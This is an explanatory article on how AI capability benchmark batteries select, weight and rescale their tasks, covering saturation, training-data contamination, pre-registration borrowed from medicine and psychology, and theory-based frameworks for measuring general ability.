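# Choosing the tasks in AI capability tests: ad hoc benchmark suites and pre-registered general tests

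## What a capability battery is and when its tasks are fixed

A capability battery is a set of tasks that evaluators give to several artificial intelligence (AI) systems to measure how capable each one is overall. Most of the systems now tested are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and respond by writing text or computer code or by operating other software. Developers quote battery results when they release a model, and customers and regulators use them to compare models. The people who choose the tasks may fix the list before any system has attempted it, or they may keep adding and removing tasks as scores come in. A reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell which they did.

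### Tasks, benchmarks and scores

A task is a problem of a specified kind, such as solving a piece of school arithmetic, repairing a bug or answering a chemistry question. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset of such problems combined with a metric, which is a rule for reducing a system's answers to one number, the score. The definition also requires that a community of researchers has adopted the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods.

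*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, describes a benchmark by its task, its metric and what those two stand in for. In its example, GSM8K, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key. GSM8K's users want to know about "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from the social sciences, and contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured with a tape.

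A benchmark score can fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure for mundane reasons. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle.

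The problem is worse for claims about general ability. Researchers came to treat GLUE, a collection of language tests, and ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, as measures of general progress. Raji and colleagues compare them to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that promises everything in the whole wide world but contains rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. They argue that if these benchmarks tested general ability, we would expect their makers to have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. Instead, the tasks looked like "samples of convenience", built from whatever the team had available.

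This objection also applies to a battery, because adding benchmarks only makes the collection of tasks larger. But several benchmarks allow a check that a single benchmark does not. If two mathematics tests both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should tend to do so on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* requires both patterns. If every benchmark correlates equally well with every other, the evaluator has evidence of some general skill at benchmarks but no grounds for calling any part of it mathematical skill. Neither pattern provides evidence about performance on work that no test in the set resembles.

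### Four decisions

The builder of a battery must decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, how to put the scores on a common scale, and what to report. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* documents all four decisions for the live index that the company uses to rank language models. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine tests, including command-line tasks, questions about long PDF documents, and physics problems.

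The index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, but tests within a category can have different weights. AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, counts for 15% of the index and the PDF test for 5%, so a point gained on AA-Briefcase moves the total three times as far. The choice of weights can change which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 90 in coding and 50 in science, while system B scores 68 in both. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 68. If science counts for 60%, A's total drops to 66 and B leads.

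Rescaling matters because the tests use different scales. Most of the nine tests yield a fraction between 0 and 1, but AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess, and has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points becomes 5 points out of 100 on that test and, after weighting, three quarters of a point on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would count double. The research group Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of its own index because that index needs scores between 0 and 1, so the scale partly determines which tasks it includes.

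Artificial Analysis also runs more than a dozen tests that don't count toward its index, on health questions, legal work and other subjects, and reports them separately, so readers can at least see what the index omits. If an evaluator ran twenty tests and published only the nine that gave tidy results, readers would not know about the other eleven.

### A range with two ends

An ad hoc suite is a battery of available benchmarks in which the evaluator can still change the list, weights or rules after the results are known. In a pre-registered test, the evaluator publishes the tasks, scoring, exclusions and planned analysis, with a date, before the results exist. Most real batteries fall between the two. To place one, it helps to ask when the evaluator fixed the list, who the evaluator was, whether developers had seen the tasks, and whether every result gets published.

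The Artificial Analysis index is close to the ad hoc end in when its tasks are fixed. It went through nine numbered versions between January and November 2026, five of which changed which tests counted. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 in September, it published the new list and the new ranking together, so the company had the scores before the public saw the list. The company is open about its changes, though. It keeps a dated public log of every version, and it wrote that it had held back changes to keep the index stable through a run of model launches.

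*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is near the other end. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered a finished protocol on March 25, 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify. Six models later qualified, and none of them existed on the registration date, so nobody could have shaped the plan around their results.

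It matters who fixes the list of tasks because developers have an interest in the outcome. Epoch AI takes some of its scores from developers' own reports, which it acknowledges may be cherry-picked. To offset this, it also runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the model.

### Secrecy, commitment and breadth

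A test can be held-out, pre-registered or general without being either of the other two, though people often speak of these as degrees of one virtue. Holding tasks out means keeping them from developers, so that nobody can train or tune a system on them. Pre-registering a test means fixing its tasks and analysis in advance, so that the evaluator can't choose them to suit a result. A test is more general when its tasks cover a wider range.

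AA-Briefcase has 91 private test tasks, but they cover only knowledge work, and Artificial Analysis has kept adjusting the scoring since launch. It has replaced the AI models that judge the submissions and changed the statistical method behind the ratings. The company reports that the later change left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. Users have to trust the company on this, which they would not need to do if the method had been registered beforehand.

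*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions alter safety scores, has commitment. The researchers registered their hypotheses, scoring rubrics and statistical models with the Open Science Framework, a public repository, before they collected data. The items came from BBQ and TruthfulQA, two public benchmarks on social bias and common misconceptions, which any developer could have trained on. The researchers departed from their plan by changing the main estimator and by reusing 600 items from the first phase in a second phase, for which they had promised new ones. They disclose both changes in the paper, and readers can check them against the registered plan.

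The Epoch Capabilities Index is broad, combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It does not require their problems to be secret, although some benchmarks, such as the advanced mathematics test FrontierMath, do have private problems. The set of benchmarks is not fixed, and Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as new benchmarks and scores arrive, so a system's value may shift slightly even when nobody has retested it.

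### Why the lists keep changing

Two pressures push evaluators to revise. One is saturation, the state of a test on which the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a formula. Take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, as fractions. Estimate the random error in the gap between them and express the gap in units of that error:

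$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An $S$ near 1 means that the differences among the top five are within the noise, and the paper calls 0.7 or above high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study were highly saturated.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the formula treats test size. It sets $m$ to the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large test sets from dominating. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the leader scores 92% and the fifth system 88%, $m$ is 20 and $S$ is about 0.84, which is highly saturated. If $m$ is instead the full 400, $S$ is about 0.03, which would make the benchmark a serviceable test. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this variation, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed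 in the same category. The formula also treats closely grouped scores as saturation at any level, so five systems stuck near 30% would count too, though Akhtar and colleagues prefer to call that stagnation.

The study found no sign that private test sets saturate more slowly. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is thin evidence either way, but the result is not surprising. Even when the questions are hidden to stop memorisation, models can saturate a test by getting better at the subject, which is what the test is meant to detect.

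The other pressure is contamination, the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a system's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that developers can contaminate training data by accident when they collect web pages that contain the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, or practice sets modelled on it. Some developers also add test items on purpose. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair jobs from public software projects. When OpenAI tested leading models, including its own, each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some of the jobs.

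*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) by showing them some solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through the test in order, writing out questions it had not been shown, along with their answers and in one case the original typing error. Over many runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction may take away too much, because ERNIE might have solved some of those items without having memorized them, but it also misses any item that a model had learned in paraphrased form. Neither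 average is a good estimate of what ERNIE can do, but a lead that depends on memorized answers is weak evidence of greater ability.

Contamination also speeds up saturation by pushing scores towards the maximum. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak first because they circulate more widely, and that the remaining useful signal comes from the hard ones. The ERNIE figures fit this only partly, since the model reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists, but only 6.9% of MMLU, which is much older and easier.

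Artificial Analysis responded to both pressures in version 4.2. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a subset of those science questions, as saturated, and doubled the share of the index based on private test material to 40%. These are reasonable grounds for changing the task list, but they also mean that the evaluator changes it after seeing the scores.

### Where pre-registration comes from

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. They might plan a clinical trial to measure five-year survival, find no benefit, and instead report an improvement in another outcome they had recorded. This is called outcome switching. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, its chance of appearing to work on at least one of twenty independent outcomes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors urged journals to publish only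 registered clinical research. Since 2009, India has required trials to be registered before they enrol their first participant.

Psychology turned to pre-registration after an embarrassment in 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show psychic ability. *Registered reports* recounts that critics objected that he had no detailed analysis plan, had reported data selectively, and had presented analyses devised after the fact as tests of a prediction. Others noticed that much of ordinary psychology was open to the same complaints. These habits became known as p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) and HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Researchers can fall into them without being dishonest. In *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018) blame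 hindsight and confirmation bias, which may lead researchers to adjust an analysis towards the answer they expected without noticing.

The remedy is a time-stamped plan, made before anyone has collected or looked at the data. Parapsychology had a version of this long before mainstream psychology did. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research showing that the field's early registered reports contained fewer significant results than its conventional articles. This would be expected if registration screens out flukes, although researchers willing to register may also have been more careful to begin with.

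The candidate benchmarks for a capability battery correspond to the candidate outcomes in a trial. An evaluator choosing eight benchmarks from twelve has 495 possible lists, even before varying the weights. Yet *Reproducibility* (2025) found that AI research venues did not require pre-registration, and protocols written for AI evaluation, such as *PREP-Eval v1.0* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, are recent. Unlike five-year survival, which means the same thing throughout a trial, a benchmark can saturate or leak between registration and the results. *PREP-Eval v1.0* therefore lets evaluators depart from the plan if they document and explain each departure.

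## How current suites decide which tasks to admit

The people who run today's large batteries mostly choose from existing benchmarks. They tend to pick one because other people use it, current models still fail it, a computer can grade it, or its answers are secret. These practical reasons are sensible, but a benchmark could meet all four and still be a poor measure of general ability.

### Epoch AI's rule and its three sources

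Epoch AI wants the benchmarks in its Capabilities Index to be diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it also considers whether it can keep each one running. Its published list, which it updates along with the index, has 59 entries. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, including FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a set of chess puzzles. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards, such as those for GDPval (OpenAI's collection of office tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). For the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, it takes scores from developers' own reports.

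Few of the 59 benchmarks meet all four criteria. Chess puzzles seem to have little economic value, and GSM8K stopped distinguishing between the leading models long ago. Epoch AI added the older tests deliberately, because a wider range of difficulty gives it more precise estimates. The criteria therefore describe what the collection should look like overall. They don't determine whether a particular benchmark is included, so two teams could apply them in good faith and end up with quite different lists.

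Epoch AI's only strict requirement for a benchmark is that its scores fall between 0 and 1. This excludes Elo-rated tests such as WebDev Arena, where visitors compare websites built by two models. Epoch AI could have kept these tests by rescaling their ratings, as Artificial Analysis does. By excluding them, it loses some evidence about what people prefer, for a reason unrelated to the quality of that evidence.

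Epoch AI has a statistical reason to prefer widely used benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models that have scores on several benchmarks, and it excludes any model with fewer than four scores. If only a few models have been tested on a new benchmark, Epoch has little data for comparing its difficulty with that of the others, however good the benchmark is.

But developers also work hardest on the tests that everyone watches. Micah Hill-Smith, cofounder of Artificial Analysis, gave competition mathematics as an example in a Latent Space podcast interview (*Artificial Analysis*, 2026). Models have become exceptionally good at it, though it has only some bearing on how people use them. Epoch AI accepts that this kind of targeting can lead it to overestimate some models. Popular benchmarks may also overlap. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their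 review reused data from earlier ones, so two well-known tests can be less independent than they appear.

### Economic value and what a program can grade

If evaluators chose tasks for their economic value, we would expect them to resemble paid work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, checked this for 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. They used a language model to match the benchmarks' tasks to occupations in a US government database. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

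Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden a suite's coverage. SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, has 2,294 software repair tasks but covers only 13.0% of the study's categories of work, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks. Even GDPval's figure is generous, since a single task is enough for a category to count as covered.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders favouring fields where they can easily write the instructions and verify the result. The review by Bean and colleagues fits this explanation: 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer, and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching is repeatable and easy to run, but it suits arithmetic much better than legal briefs.

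Realistic tasks can have the same problem, because the grading program may check only a small part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In one task, the system must write a script that uploads user records from a file to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. The researchers wrote three scripts that altered the data, and all three passed every test, though one extra check caught them. In 13 of the 25 public tasks in that part of the benchmark, a system could pass after changing data it was supposed to preserve.

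Automatic grading can be stricter. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis uses, agents carry out chores across simulated business applications. Some checks test whether the agent achieved what the task required, and others, called guardrails, test whether it disturbed anything that was in order at the start. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. This would catch a script that corrupted the user records, as long as somebody had written a check for it. Programs like these can't adequately grade reports and presentations, so Artificial Analysis uses panels of AI models to judge them. That lets it include more office work, but the scores depend partly on the judges' preferences.

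### Secrecy and cost

Private tasks protect a battery against contamination, and evaluators now give them a lot of weight. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, it reported that 60% of the index relied on private test sets or held-out answers. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks, so readers have to trust the people who wrote and checked them. Hua and colleagues found the weak checks in APEX-SWE by reading its public test code. Nobody outside could do the same for the 132 private tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that makes up 15% of the index.

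Cost also limits how many tasks an evaluator can include. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the operators of one academic leaderboard spent about $40,000 evaluating agents on nine benchmarks, with only one run per configuration. The median cost of a single run on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified was $163, and the most expensive run cost $1,600. Hill-Smith recalled that Artificial Analysis spent only hundreds of dollars on all its benchmarking in its early days. In version 5, the ten highest-scoring models in the announcement cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task.

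As a result, half of the Intelligence Index comes from four tests with 267 tasks in total. The smallest has 40 physics problems. If those were drawn at random from a large pool, a system that could solve 60% of the pool might easily score 8 points above or below that by luck. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, which reduces the noise from a model's answers varying from run to run, but not the noise from which 40 problems are on the test.

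### What the weights imply

Version 5 divides its nine tests among four equally weighted categories. The last column below shows each test's weight divided by its number of tasks, which is roughly how many points out of 100 depend on a single task.

| Category | Test | Content | Tasks | Weight | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects | 91 | 15% | 0.165 |
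| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Chores across business software | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 100 | 5% | 0.050 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | 0.114 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% | 0.152 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% | 0.214 |
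| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | 0.250 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 3,000 | 15% | 0.005 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% | 0.010 |

One CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions or 50 from AA-Omniscience. If every task counted equally, the 4,000 questions in the general category would make up 78% of the index and the physics problems less than 1%. No weighting is neutral, because whoever sets the weights has to decide how much a physics problem matters compared with a factual question.

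Artificial Analysis doesn't explain, in its methodology or in the announcement, why it weights the four categories equally. It used equal weights in version 4.0, in January 2026. In June it changed them to 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and scientific reasoning and 18% for general, "to further emphasize agentic tasks". In October it went back to 25% each. Its four published principles (standardized, unbiased, zero-shot and transparent) concern how it runs the tests. In the podcast, Hill-Smith said the company had made the index harder over time, widened the range of uses it covers and moved it closer to what developers care about. Those are good reasons to include office work, but they don't favor a 25% weight for agents over 34%.

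The choice of weights can change a model's score by about a point. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, breaks their results down by category. Mistral Large 4 gets 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which averages to 26. With the June weights, counting knowledge work as the agents category, it would get about 27.2. Hill-Smith said the company runs enough repeats to be confident in the index to within a point either way, but that margin covers only variation between runs, not the choice of weights. When version 5 launched, the top two models scored 58 and 57.

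Giving each category equal weight also does not give different abilities equal weight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, but in both tests the system works on a command line through the same agent software. A model that is unusually good at working this way gains in two categories, and the two tests together make up a quarter of the index.

### How difficulty decides what a test can separate

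Evaluators also choose tasks by how hard they are for current models. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts when it launched. Artificial Analysis therefore counts only the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can solve all 30 easier problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so dropping those problems nearly doubles the gap.

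Whether that is an improvement depends on which systems the evaluator wants to compare. A common statistical model treats each system as having an ability $\theta$ and each task as having a difficulty $b$, and gives the chance of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A task that the system passes with probability $p$ provides information $p(1-p)$ about the system's ability $\theta$. This is highest when the system has an even chance of passing and falls towards zero when success or failure is nearly certain. The error in the estimate of $\theta$ is approximately one over the square root of the total information from all the tasks.

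A test with 100 tasks, all of difficulty 0, measures a system of ability 0 with an error of 0.20. For a system of ability 4, which passes about 98% of the tasks, the error is 0.75. If the test instead has 20 tasks at each of the difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the errors become 0.32 and 0.36. Adding tasks can reduce the error at every ability, but an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between high precision over a narrow range of abilities and moderate precision over a wide one.

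Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis choose tasks differently because they have different purposes. Epoch AI compares models released years apart, so it needs easy tests for the old ones. Artificial Analysis built its index mainly to compare current models, and in version 5 it removed questions that had become too easy. But a test can also be too hard to distinguish between weak models. Most of the open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) that Artificial Analysis ran on Terminal-Bench-Science scored under 10%. The test has 70 tasks, so scores of 6% and 9% differ by about two tasks.

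### Choosing tasks by their statistics

Ndzomga turned this reasoning into a rule for shortening agent benchmarks, which keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Ndzomga tested the rule on published results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and chose the tasks without using any results from the agents under test. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. Rankings from the shortened versions had a mean correlation of 0.94 with those from the full versions, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest correlation was 0.87.

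Randomly selecting the same number of tasks did about as well as the rule on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where both methods averaged 0.98. On a web navigation benchmark, random selection averaged 0.81 against 0.92 for the rule, and an unlucky draw scored as low as 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse than either method, because a task that almost every agent fails gives little information about which agent is better. The rule requires enough tasks of middling difficulty, and it failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where only four of 65 tasks fell in that range.

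These correlations are less impressive than they look. Removing a task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, can't change the order of the agents. Most of the differences in the full ranking come from tasks that some agents pass and others fail, and the rule keeps those tasks. The full score also includes the selected tasks, so the two rankings are partly based on the same data. The result supports using the selected tasks to get roughly the same ranking at lower cost, which was Ndzomga's aim.

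A shortened test that preserves the ranking may still misstate how well each agent does. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, adapted the same rule to ten agent benchmarks, taking the 20% of tasks with pass rates closest to one half. They used each subset to estimate an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, the median error was 20.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a random subset. The typical agent fails 73% of SWE-Bench Pro, so a subset of tasks that about half the agents pass will overstate its success rate. Over the ten benchmarks together, random selection was significantly more accurate.

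A shortened suite can agree perfectly with the full suite and still measure the wrong thing, because it inherits the full suite's faults. Suppose an evaluator has 300 tasks meant to measure legal skill, but all of them actually test spelling. The 100 most informative tasks would reproduce the full suite's ranking, but both would rank models by how well they spell. Ndzomga acknowledges this problem, describing benchmark tasks as a convenience sample and citing research that found validity failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Some let a trivial agent pass, and others gave credit for incorrect work.

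Ndzomga argues that such faults affect rankings less than scores, since a flaw that shifts or stretches every score in the same way leaves the order intact. That is true of uniform flaws, but leaving out a whole area of work doesn't affect every system equally, because some would have done better at it than others. Six different models lead at least one of the nine tests in version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 even though it is 12 points behind the leader on the overall index. With that much variation, a different selection of tests could easily change the order.

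### A sample without a population

There is still a good case for building a battery from available tests, in large part because it is fast. FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as the version of the index that includes it. The people who build the individual tests also know their subjects. Open-source maintainers helped write FrontierCode, and working scientists contributed to Terminal-Bench-Science. A single team designing all of this from scratch would need years, and many of its tasks might be too easy by the time it finished. Using existing tests also lets Epoch AI report values for 264 models, because other people had already tested many of them. For somebody who has to pick a model this month, a well-run ad hoc suite is probably the best guide available.

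The main objection to current suites is that nobody has defined the population of tasks they sample. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the view of the whole electorate, because the voters were drawn at random from a known population. Bean and colleagues describe benchmark items similarly, as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get.

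Those figures concern the questions inside individual benchmarks. An evaluator who assembles a battery also chooses the benchmarks by judgement, which adds a second layer of selection. The usual margin of error treats the chosen list as fixed and estimates how much a score might change if the evaluator ran the same tests again. Readers have no comparable figure for how much the score would change with another equally reasonable list.

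Asgari and colleagues show that when the population of tasks is known, an evaluator can estimate an agent's success rate from a sample. One of their methods sorts a benchmark's tasks into groups by features such as task type, software project and length, then takes tasks from each group in turn. It had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. With 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it estimated one agent's full success rate to within 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. But on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. Sorting tasks into groups helps only if agents perform differently across the groups and the method draws from them in sensible proportions.

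An evaluator could build a general battery by sampling from the occupations that Wang and colleagues used, drawing tasks in proportion to the number of people doing each kind of work. This would cut computing and mathematics to 7.6% of the total and give management and law a larger share. The evaluator would still have to choose how to weight the jobs, since weighting by pay would give a different battery from weighting by headcount. Either battery would reflect the American labour market, including much physical work that a language model can't do, and would leave out anything useful that nobody currently does for a living. The score would estimate how much of today's paid work a system can do, which is a narrower claim than general ability but one that other researchers could check by drawing a fresh sample.

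## Deriving the tasks from a theory of ability

An evaluator can also start by defining the parts of general ability and then find tasks for each one. This answers Raji and colleagues' complaint that nobody had chosen the tasks in GLUE and ImageNet from a theory of the abilities involved. It also makes gaps easier to see. If the theory includes memory, an evaluator checking the tasks against it will see that a memory test is missing, while someone assembling a suite from available benchmarks could leave memory out without noticing.

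### Ten domains from human psychology

Psychologists give large groups of people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others and, to a lesser extent, on arithmetic and puzzles. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of this work, arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

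*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities. The paper assigned 10 points out of 100 to each of ten domains and split each domain into narrower abilities with example tasks, many adapted from tests for people. It graded OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

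| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
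| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An early draft gave GPT-5 58%, but the domain scores add up to 57, and that is the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now report.

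The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most useful result. Both models scored well on knowledge but could not store new experiences and recall them days later, which nearly every healthy adult can do. None of the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index measures this, so its readers would not learn about the weakness.

The total is harder to interpret. Visual processing, auditory processing and working memory for images and sounds account for 28 points, so a model that handled only text could not score above 72, however well it reasoned. GPT-5 gained 12 of its 30 extra points in those areas. The weights within each domain are also matters of judgement. Fluency, which includes listing uses for a pencil, is worth 6 points, and not making things up is worth 4. Both models got 4 points for the first and none for the second.

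The theory has an advantage here because nobody devised it to make a language model look good or bad. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes this independent origin from the choices people still have to make when applying the theory to AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the scores. The first choice is which domains to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a standard list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and movement, and they count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two domains where McGrew's list has one. Combining those two memory domains and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would give GPT-5 a score of 61%.

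The total can also hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the sum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the domain scores in ways that penalise severe deficits. With a geometric mean, for example, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its whole score zero.

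Developers can often work around a model's weakness, for example by pasting the history of a project into the prompt instead of giving the model a lasting memory, or by letting it search the web for facts it can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of general ability. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to find out which abilities a model has, but a customer who only wants the right answer may not care where it came from.

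The most serious objection is that the definition compares AI with a well-educated adult without measuring any adults. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and invite anyone to grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so two graders could use different questions and reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that 100% represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, not just somebody with a college degree. Without results from people, nobody knows how many well-educated adults would reach 100%, or even 80%.

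### Google DeepMind's human baseline

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

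They want evaluators to test each faculty with several private tasks in different formats, and an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population demographically, except that everyone in it should have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each faculty, the evaluator would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single score.

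This gives "human level" a definite meaning, but the level depends on how the evaluator interprets the profile. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11 (assuming normally distributed scores). So a system could fall short of the standard and still be more capable overall than most people in the sample.

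Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on whether tools may make up for a model's weaknesses. They would test a product as a whole, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. But they acknowledge that a memory test becomes a search test if the system can look up the answer. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools. A model with poor recall and good web search could therefore do badly under the AGI definition and well under this framework.

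But the framework is still a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks are not good enough to profile real ones. Many of the best benchmarks are public, and there are large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

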